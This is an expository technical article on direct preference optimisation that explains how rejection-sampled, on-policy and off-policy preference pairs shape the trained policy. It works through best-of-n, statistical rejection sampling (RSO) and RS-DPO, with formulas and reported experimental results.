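# Rejection-sampled data in direct preference optimisation: on-policy samples, off-policy samples and distribution shift

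## Preference optimisation, rejection sampling and the meaning of on-policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model on such judgements and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that score well. DPO instead trains the language model directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as one would train a classifier, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

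Many developers produce preference pairs by sampling several responses per prompt from a model, scoring them and keeping only some. Much of the field calls this rejection sampling. The responses may come from the model being trained, an older version of it, or a different model, and the choice affects what the trained model learns from DPO.

### One prompt through the pipeline

A developer first trains a pretrained model on example prompts with good answers. This step, supervised fine-tuning, produces the SFT model. The SFT model picks each next word partly at random, so it can write four different answers to a prompt such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." A reward model then scores the four answers, say at 1.4, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The developer labels the best answer "chosen" and the worst "rejected", discards the middle two, and does the same for thousands of other prompts.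 The chosen answers follow the best-of-n distribution, which favours high-scoring answers more than the SFT model does. DPO then trains the SFT model on the pairs. The recipe takes its scoring step from RLHF and its training step from DPO.

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) applied this method to the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using a reward model with 27 billion parameters to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on agents that carry out long research tasks, formed four pairs per task by matching each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst. It then dropped any pair whose preferred attempt did not score higher than the other, which left about 21,000 pairs.

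Researchers often test whether the trained model has improved with AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test with 805 prompts. GPT-4 Preview, an OpenAI model from 2023, judges the tested model's answers against its own. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a logistic regression predicts the judge's verdict from the prompt, the model and the difference in length, so the effect of length can be removed from the win rate. The correction raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, from 0.93 to 0.98. It can also change a win rate considerably. One model in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) won 30.49% of its comparisons before the correction and 24.17% after it, and both figures depend on the verdicts of a single AI judge.

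### The objective and the loss

RLHF and DPO share a goal. Both look for the policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $r(x,y)$ the reward. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and beta ($\beta$) sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy might collapse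 onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over beta, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. In the sky example, the best answer outscored the worst by 1.0. With beta at 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the reference odds of the best answer over the worst by $e^2$, or about 7.4. With beta at 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward.

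Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets around this with some algebra. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

When the trained policy stands in for $\pi^*$, the first term on the right is its implicit reward. The second term depends on the prompt alone, so it vanishes as soon as one compares two responses to the same prompt. Comparison is all that the usual model of preferences requires. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

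$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of zero means a coin flip, and the gap of 1.0 between the two sky answers means that labellers prefer the better one about 73% of the time. Putting the implicit reward into this formula and asking for the policy that makes the observed labels most likely yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

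$D$ is the set of pairs, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with trainable weights $\theta$, and $h_\theta$ its implicit reward. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the implied preference is one half for every pair. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the implied preferences closer to the labels. If many labellers judged the sky pair and split 73 to 27, the loss for that pair would be lowest at an implicit reward gap of about 1.0.

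The formula has no term for the source of $y_w$ and $y_l$. The source matters only through $D$, because it affects which responses appear in the data and how often.

### Where a response comes from

An on-policy sample is a response drawn from the policy at its current weights. Off-policy samples are either stale samples, which came from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, or outside samples, which another model or a person wrote.

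The four sky answers start on-policy and become off-policy during training, although their text stays the same. DPO starts from the SFT model, so at the first training step the model being trained is the one that wrote the answers. Once its weights change, the answers are samples from an earlier model, now kept only as the frozen reference, and they become more off-policy as the model learns. For samples from the reference policy, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ in the DPO loss measures this shift by comparing how likely the response is now with how likely it was when the model wrote it. A run that reached the ideal policy at a beta of 0.5 would have shifted the odds between the two sky answers 7.4-fold since sampling.

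DPO has used samples from outside the reference policy from the beginning. In the outline by Rafailov and colleagues, the reference policy generates both responses, but they add that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets. When the SFT model behind such a dataset is unavailable, they first train a reference policy on the chosen responses. This narrows the distribution shift, which is the gap between the distribution that produced the data and the reference policy used in the loss.

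Papers define "on-policy" differently. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows reinforcement learning usage, in which only responses sampled from the current policy are on-policy, and replayed responses from earlier policies are off-policy. Li and Khashabi count responses sampled from either the SFT model or the current policy as on-policy, and note in a footnote that reinforcement learning researchers draw the line elsewhere. In *P²-DPO* (2026), a response is on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, so a response that the model didn't write could qualify. This threshold is awkward for long responses, because their total probability is tiny even when the model wrote them itself. For example, a response of 200 tokens (word fragments) with an average probability of one half per token has a total probability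 of about $10^{-60}$.

| What counts as on-policy | Fresh draw from the current policy | SFT draw, midway through DPO | Response by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights only | yes | no | no |
| Current or SFT weights | yes | yes | no |
| Enough probability under the reference | if likely enough | if likely enough | if likely enough |

When two papers report opposite results for "on-policy DPO", one may have used samples that were all drawn before training, and the other samples drawn during it. The word "online" is not enough to tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues point out that "online" and "offline" usually describe whether new data keep arriving during training, not who produced the data. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) add in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that many methods labelled "online" collect data in batches between model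 updates, and that some of those batches include off-policy responses.

### Coverage

Labels for origin say nothing about how useful the samples are. For that, theorists use coverage: how well the sampling distribution reaches the responses that a better policy would give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of

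$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy of interest and $\mu$ the distribution that produced the data. A large ratio means poor coverage. Suppose the ideal policy would explain the sky with a certain good analogy 30% of the time, and compare two samplers:

- Sampler A uses the analogy 10% of the time: 0.30 / 0.10 = 3.
- Sampler B uses it 0.03% of the time: 0.30 / 0.0003 = 1,000.

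With four draws per prompt, sampler A produces the analogy at least once for about a third of such prompts, and sampler B for roughly one in 830. The reward model can select the analogy only when it is among the sampled answers.

The strength of the requirement depends on which policies the data must cover. Song and colleagues distinguish global coverage, which bounds the ratio for every possible policy, from local coverage, which bounds it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. They prove that DPO needs global coverage for a guarantee, while local coverage is enough for RLHF, because RLHF samples from the policy during training and so can check directly how far it has moved. Kim and colleagues show that, in a simplified class of policies, the worst-case error of any method that learns from $n$ pairs drawn from the starting model shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{C/n}$,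 where $C$ is a related measure that is larger when coverage is worse. If $C is a hundred times larger, reaching the same error can therefore take a hundred times as many pairs.

### Why origin should not matter, and why it does

In the ideal case the theory says that the writer of the responses makes no difference at all. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that minimising the DPO loss on Bradley-Terry labels amounts to minimising

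$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)\big),$$

where $n(x,y,y')$ counts how often a pair occurs, $p^*$ is the true preference probability and $p_\theta$ the one that the policy implies. Each KL term is zero when the two probabilities agree. If some policy makes them agree for every pair at once, that policy minimises the sum whatever the counts are. A change of sampler changes only the counts. It is like fitting a straight line to points that already lie on one: repeating some of the points a thousand times does not move the line.

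The argument depends on four conditions. The sampler must have full support, so that any response the ideal policy might give can appear in the data; *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* shows in its appendix that the loss does not constrain responses outside the sampler's support. The data must be unlimited, so that the observed frequencies match the true ones. The label noise must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the trained model must be flexible enough to express the ideal policy. Under these conditions, DPO has the same optimum whether the samples are stale, outside or on-policy.

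Real pipelines don't fully meet any of these conditions. Full support means little for a language model, which gives almost any text some tiny probability. Zhao and colleagues therefore work with "effective support", the behaviour that occurs with appreciable probability, and this can be narrow. Real datasets are also far from unlimited. *OffSeeker* has 21,000 pairs, and Li and Khashabi train on a single pair per prompt.

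The condition on labels fails in two opposite ways. Human labels have noise but may not fit any single reward. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of three people who each rank three answers consistently. When their votes are pooled, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two votes to one. No assignment of rewards can produce that cycle. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call the independence from sampling "fragile" because it depends on Bradley-Terry. A reward model prevents cycles, since its scores always give a consistent ranking, but the usual pipeline also removes the noise. Bradley-Terry labellers would prefer the worse sky answer 27% of the time, whereas a developer who sorts by score never labels it "chosen".

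The derivation of DPO treats the policy as fully flexible, like a table with a free entry for every possible response to every prompt. A neural network has far fewer weights than such a table has entries, and Gopalan and colleagues argue that it typically cannot match all the preferences at once. It has to compromise between pairs, and the pairs that occur most often in the data have the most influence.

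## How samples are drawn and selected

In the sky example, the developer kept the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers. Other pipelines make a weighted random draw from 64 answers, or keep every pair whose scores differ by at least a set amount. Each rule produces a different distribution of training data from the same SFT model, and for a small case one can calculate the difference by hand.

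### Best-of-n

Suppose the SFT model can answer a prompt only with A, B or C, which have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model scores A lowest and C highest. A developer draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest score. That answer is A only if all four draws are A, which has probability $0.6^4$, or about 0.13. It is A or B if no draw is C, which has probability $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, so the probability of keeping B is about 0.53. The probability of keeping C is the remaining 0.34.

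The same subtraction works for any number of draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the best-of-n distribution as

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula assumes that no two responses tie. It depends only on the order of the scores: C ends up at 0.34 whether its reward is slightly above B's or far above it.

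The KL divergence of this distribution from the SFT model is

$$0.13\log\frac{0.13}{0.6}+0.53\log\frac{0.53}{0.3}+0.34\log\frac{0.34}{0.1}\approx 0.52,$$

with natural logarithms. Many papers have instead used the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 0.64 for four draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound and not, as those papers assumed, the exact value.

A picture explains the bound. Lay the answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, each taking up a length equal to its probability, so that A covers 0 to 0.6, B covers 0.6 to 0.9 and C the rest. Drawing an answer then amounts to picking a random point $u$ on the line, and best-of-n amounts to taking the largest of $n$ points. The largest point has density $nu^{n-1}$, and its KL divergence from a uniform point is

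$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the average of $\log u$ for the largest point is $-1/n$. A developer sees only which answer the point falls on, not the point itself. Discarding information can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the formula is a ceiling.

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the SFT model, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is an upper bound that is close to the true value when the model rarely writes the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely response. This error is usually negligible for long answers but not for short factual ones. On the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the bound was already loose at about 20 draws. With two equally likely answers,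 the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. Papers that plotted quality against the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n drifted from the SFT model.

The gain is limited for a similar reason. If one draws $n+1$ answers from the SFT model and gives $n$ of them to best-of-n and one to the SFT model, the highest-scoring answer is in the first group with probability $n/(n+1)$, and ties can only lower best-of-n's win rate. Best-of-4 therefore beats the SFT model at most 80% of the time as scored by the reward model, and 76% of the time in the three-answer example if a tie counts as half a win.

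DPO needs rejected answers as well as chosen ones, and pairing the best of four samples with the worst produces a rather lopsided dataset. In the example, 52% of prompts yield the pair B over A, 33% yield C over A, and fewer than 2% yield C over B. The remaining 14% yield no pair because all four samples are the same. The dataset hardly ever includes a comparison between B and C, the two best answers, although a well-trained policy would put most of its probability on them.

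### Statistical rejection sampling

Liu, Zhao and colleagues at Google (2023) proposed an early alternative in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. Their method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), draws both members of each pair from an estimate of the ideal policy.

Nobody can sample from the ideal policy directly, since its normalising constant $Z(x)$ is unknown. Statistical rejection sampling, a much older technique, gets around this by drawing from a distribution that one can sample and throwing away draws at random, so that the survivors follow the target. The rule is to accept a draw $y$ with probability

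$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $M$ is the largest value of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ over all responses. That ratio equals $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, so $M$ is $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)/Z$. The unknown constant cancels, and the acceptance probability becomes

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

With beta at 0.5, the best of the four sky answers would always pass. The other three, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, would pass with probabilities of 0.37, 0.25 and 0.14.

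RSO applies the rule to one prompt as follows:

1. The SFT model writes 64 candidate answers.
2. A ranking model, trained on human preference pairs, compares each candidate with one baseline answer picked at random from the SFT model's output. If it puts the candidate's chance of being better at $p$, the candidate's reward is $\log(p/(1-p))$.
3. The algorithm goes through the candidates and accepts each with the probability above, taking $r_{\max}$ to be the highest reward still in the pool.
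4. It removes the accepted answers, recalculates the maximum and starts another round, until it has eight.
5. The eight answers form four pairs, and the ranking model labels the better answer in each.

This takes 67 comparisons per prompt, 63 for the rewards and four for the labels. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time.

Accepted answers are guaranteed to follow the ideal policy only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates, the eight accepted answers are an approximate sample, because the method uses the highest reward in the pool in place of the highest possible reward, and because removing accepted answers shifts the proportions from round to round.

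Best-of-n is the limit of this procedure as beta goes to zero. The acceptance probability then goes to zero for every candidate scoring below the maximum and stays at one for the maximum, so the first answer accepted is the best of the 64, and continuing until eight are accepted gives the top eight. As beta grows, the method accepts every candidate and returns plain SFT samples. Liu and colleagues criticise best-of-n for relying too heavily on the reward model. They tested beta values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found that 0.5 worked best. However, they measured win rates with the same ranking model that had selected and labelled the data, so the test is weak evidence about whether best-of-n relies too heavily on that model.

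To compare the rules in the three-answer example, let A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The table also includes a rule that Beirami and colleagues analyse, in which the developer keeps drawing answers until one reaches a set reward, here 0.5.

| Rule | A | B | C | KL from SFT model | Win rate against SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 50% |
| Statistical rejection sampling, beta 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 69% |
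| Best-of-4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 76% |
| Best-of-5 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 80% |
| First answer at least as good as B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 80% |

Statistical rejection sampling and best-of-4 produce C equally often, but statistical rejection sampling produces A twice as often as best-of-4 does, because a reward gap of 1.0 at a beta of 0.5 is too small to justify removing A. Best-of-5 wins about as often as the score threshold and stays closer to the SFT model, but the threshold needs only 2.5 draws on average instead of five. Beirami and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general, that best-of-n gives more quality for a given KL divergence and a threshold gives more reward for a given amount of computation.

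### Should pairs come from the ideal policy?

Liu and colleagues justify RSO by arguing that DPO's data should be sampled from the ideal policy. DPO estimates that policy, they reason, and maximum likelihood estimation requires samples from the policy being estimated.

DPO learns from labels on given pairs of responses, and under Bradley-Terry and the other ideal conditions, any full-support sampler leads to the same optimum. Liu and colleagues themselves note that the preference equation behind DPO does not depend on where the two responses come from. The argument would be right if DPO learned a distribution by imitating samples from it, as supervised fine-tuning does.

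Chen and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry is also necessary. With unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, the DPO optimum is the same for all full-support samplers if and only if a single set of rewards reproduces every preference probability exactly. Suppose labellers prefer B to A, C to B, and C to A, each 80% of the time. An 80% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4, so the first two preferences imply a gap of about 2.8 between A and C. But a gap of 2.8 would mean that labellers prefer C to A 94% of the time, so no set of rewards fits all three preferences. Data made up mostly of A–C pairs will move the fitted gap between A and C towards 1.4, and data made up mostly of A–B and B–C pairs will move it towards 2.8. Collecting more data in the same proportions won't remove this difference.

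RSO can fall into this case. Its ranking model compares two answers and outputs a preference, and its design doesn't force those preferences to fit one set of rewards. The choice of sampler can therefore affect the result, but this doesn't show that the ideal policy is the best sampler. A better defence of RSO is that its pairs concentrate on good answers, so a policy that can't fit every pair will more closely fit the ones that matter once the model is in use.

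RSO's sampling also does not match its loss. It samples with beta at 0.5 but sets the corresponding constant in the loss to 0.05. By DPO's derivation, making the constant ten times smaller moves the target policy's log-odds ten times as far from the SFT model's, so the sampled pairs come from a policy much closer to the SFT model than the one the loss targets.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how DPO leaves the probability of good answers undetermined when the sampler misses them. If the data contain only answers A and B, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities, but C, a good answer missing from the data, can have a probability of 0.01 or 0.9. They recommend including more high-quality responses. RSO's selection does this, provided the SFT model generates such responses.

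Later work asked which pairs let DPO learn fastest, and arrived at a different design. DPO's gradient for a pair is proportional to the gap between the true preference probability and the one the policy implies. The sigmoid is steep near zero and flat further out, so a small error in the implicit reward produces about 14 times less gradient when the true reward gap is 4 than when it is 0. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, correct for this by mixing two kinds of pairs. In one kind, both responses are uniform draws from the possible answers. In the other, one response is a draw that favours high reward in proportion to $e^{r}$, and its partner a draw that favours low reward in proportion to $e^{-r}$. With suitable weights, a pair with reward gap $z$ counts in proportion to

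$$2+e^{z}+e^{-z}=\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)},$$

which is exactly the inverse of the sigmoid's slope. Errors then shrink at a similar rate for every pair.

In theory, the mixture converges much faster than uniform sampling. With uniform sampling, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$, or about 0.005 after ten steps. With the mixture, convergence is quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step once the policy is close to the solution. These proofs assume a policy with a separate entry for each response, exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. For language models, Shi and colleagues replace the unknown true reward with the policy's implicit reward, and report an improvement of more than 7.4% over ordinary DPO on Safe-RLHF, a preference dataset about safety.

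Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) reach a similar design in *PILAF* by different reasoning. They show that drawing both responses from the current policy makes DPO's gradient deviate from the direction that most improves the true objective. Their sampler draws some pairs from the current policy and builds the others from two altered copies of it, one tilted towards responses with high implicit reward and the other away from them. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward model in place of human labellers, this reduced the annotation and computation needed by over 40% when training proceeded in rounds.

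Both designs pair a better response with a worse one, whereas RSO draws the two responses from the same improved distribution. In this respect, the ordinary best-versus-worst rule is closer to the later theory than RSO is, though it omits the evenly matched pairs that make up the rest of the mixture.

### What RSO's experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested three sources of pairs under the same DPO loss. One run used the original human-labelled pairs, whose responses came from various other models. Another used eight responses per prompt, sampled from the SFT model and labelled by the ranking model. The third used pairs generated with RSO. The policy was T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, and the ranking model had 11 billion.

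The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering the requests for help in Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The main measure, AutoSxS, used the larger Google model PaLM 2-L to judge each output against a target text from the dataset. The figures are win rates in percent. The two bottom rows are baselines that do not use rejected answers. RAFT fine-tunes the model on the best sample for each prompt, and ReST fine-tunes it on every sample whose reward, rescaled from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.7.

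| Training data | Reddit summaries | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|
| Original human-labelled pairs | 67.7 | 24.0 |
| SFT samples | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| RSO samples | 71.9 | 41.0 |
| Best sample only (RAFT) | 53.8 | 25.0 |
| Samples above a threshold (ReST) | 34.4 | 15.6 |

On Anthropic HH, moving from the original pairs to RSO gained 17.0 points. Switching to plain SFT samples added 15.6 of these, and statistical rejection sampling added the other 1.4. The switch to SFT samples introduced on-policy data, but it also replaced human labels with a ranking model's, raised the number of pairs per prompt from one to four, and took the prompts from the fine-tuning set. The experiment did not isolate the effect of each change. On Reddit, by contrast, SFT samples added 1.3 points and RSO a further 2.8.

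An additional test on Reddit casts some doubt on the need for RSO's particular distribution. Liu and colleagues ran a knockout tournament among all 64 SFT samples, in which winners go on to meet other winners and every match becomes a training pair, so good answers appear in more pairs. The tournament scored 71.1, against 71.9 for RSO with eight samples. Using all 64 samples without a tournament scored only 68.8, so the emphasis on good answers seems to matter more than the number of samples. The gap of 0.8 between RSO and the tournament is small, and the paper reports both 69.0 and 68.5, in different tables, for what appears to be the same run on eight SFT samples.

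The ranking of the three sources also depends on the judge. Human raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared Reddit summaries from the three DPO models and chose those of the model trained on RSO samples 48% of the time, on the original pairs 21% and on SFT samples 10%. AutoSxS also ranked RSO first but put the original pairs last. On Anthropic HH the raters' order matched AutoSxS's, with 31% for RSO, 22% for SFT samples and 15% for the original pairs. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 11-billion-parameter policy, the three sources were within one point of each other on Reddit (85.0, 85.7 and 86.0) but still far apart on Anthropic HH (52.8, 66.8 and 70.3).

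Fine-tuning on the best samples did poorly, although on Anthropic HH, RAFT scored slightly higher than DPO trained on the original pairs. Even there, it scored far below DPO trained on the model's own samples. Fine-tuning raises the probability of good answers without using the information that others were worse. In this comparison, RAFT and ReST were each run for only one round, though both can run for several.

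### RS-DPO: every pair above a threshold

Researchers at Amazon proposed a simpler rule soon afterwards. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, had the SFT model write 16 answers per prompt and scored each with a reward model. They then went through all 120 possible pairs and kept those in which

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\tau}\right)>\eta.$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, the left side is the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller prefers the better answer, so a threshold $\eta$ of 0.85 keeps only pairs with a reward gap above 1.73. The four sky answers would yield no pairs, since the best and worst differ by only 1.0. A prompt that produces both excellent and terrible answers can yield dozens, so the rule selects among prompts as well as answers. On 10,300 prompts from Anthropic HH, a threshold of 0.85 left 32,640 pairs, about three per prompt.

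Khaki and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, fine-tuned on 9,000 conversations. Using the same prompts, they compared their rule with several other methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF at the time. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. It also judged their win rate against an older OpenAI model on 300 questions from the first version of AlpacaEval.

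| Method (Anthropic HH prompts) | Pairs or prompts | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, % (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 5.12 | 60.2 (2.8) |
| Fine-tuning on the best sample | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2 (2.8) |
| PPO | 10,300 | 5.22 | 69.2 (2.7) |
| DPO, original annotation | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3 (2.8) |
| DPO, best-vs-random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 (2.6) |
| DPO, best-vs-worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 (2.6) |
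| RS-DPO, threshold 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 (2.5) |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 (2.5) |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 (2.3) |

RS-DPO has the highest figures in both columns, but its lead over best-vs-worst is mostly within the noise. At a threshold of 0.85, it leads by 1.7 points on AlpacaEval, with a standard error of about 3.6 for the difference, assuming the two results are independent. Only the threshold of 0.80 produced a lead of about two standard errors, and it used six times as many pairs. On prompts from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, RS-DPO with the 0.80 threshold and the same reward model scored 67.6, below PPO at 69.8 and fine-tuning on the best sample at 71.0. With the stricter threshold of 0.85, it scored 74.9.

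To control for sample size, Khaki and colleagues used a threshold of 0.90 to cut their data to an average of one pair per prompt. On Anthropic HH, their method's MT-Bench score fell from 5.44 to 5.37, against 5.34 for best-vs-worst with the same number of pairs. They conclude that sample size has no impact on their method's advantage, but a lead of 0.03 on 80 conversations, without a standard error, is no real evidence of an advantage. On WebGPT, the reduced dataset scored 5.35 and best-vs-worst scored 5.24, but the two figures are not comparable because best-vs-worst used a weaker reward model. They report no AlpacaEval results for this control.

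The choice of rejected answer made a clearer difference on MT-Bench. Best-vs-random used the same chosen answers as best-vs-worst but scored 0.27 lower, slightly below the SFT model. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a random rejected answer is sometimes a good one, and DPO then makes the model less likely to produce it. On AlpacaEval the difference was 2.5 points, again within the noise.

The WebGPT runs also compare original pairs with the model's own samples somewhat more cleanly than RSO's experiments do. For one set of runs, Khaki and colleagues trained the reward model only on the WebGPT human preferences that labelled the original pairs. Both sets of labels therefore derive from the same human judgements, although a reward model labelled the new pairs. With 12,193 pairs in each case, best-vs-worst on the model's own answers scored 69.2, against 65.6 for the original pairs. This 3.6-point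 advantage is in the same direction as RSO's result but is slightly smaller than its standard error.

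## The policy DPO aims for, given the origin of the pairs

The derivation of DPO assumes that a labeller compares two sampled responses and gives a noisy preference. With rejection sampling, the developer instead takes the chosen response from one distribution, such as best-of-n, and the rejected response from another, such as plain SFT samples. The policy DPO aims for then depends on how the two distributions differ, and in one idealised setting that policy has an exact formula.

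### The density-ratio formula

Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of the chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ the distribution of the rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if the two responses in each pair are independent draws from these distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

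They prove it by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, but there is a shorter route through the Bradley-Terry model. Take any two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt. Pairs with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with the roles swapped in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. Among all pairs of $a$ and $b$, the share in which $a$ is the chosen response is therefore

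$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ in place of the reward, so the data look as if noisy labellers had judged every response by that quantity. DPO matches all the shares when its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, equals $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula for the policy. A real network is not fully flexible, so it may only come close to this policy.

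DPO favours responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The reward model's scores affect the policy only by changing those two frequencies.

The chosen and rejected responses must be independent given the prompt, and ordinary preference data violate this condition. When a labeller compares two responses sampled from one model, the label makes the chosen and rejected responses dependent, because if the chosen one is poor, the rejected one is probably even worse. Chen and colleagues describe the optimum for such data only through a condition it must satisfy. For every response, the policy's implied average win rate against the sampler must equal the actual average win rate.

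The density-ratio formula is still a fair approximation for such data when preferences are mild. The model in the earlier example answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If Bradley-Terry labellers judge pairs of its answers and the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, DPO recovers a gap of 1.0 between A and C, and the formula gives 0.97. But if the rewards are four times as large, the true gap is 4 and the formula gives only 2.9.

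### Pairs from the model's own samples

Suppose a developer picks each chosen response by best-of-n and draws the rejected one separately from the SFT model, which also serves as the reference. If beta is 1, the SFT probabilities cancel, and the policy that DPO targets is exactly the best-of-n distribution.

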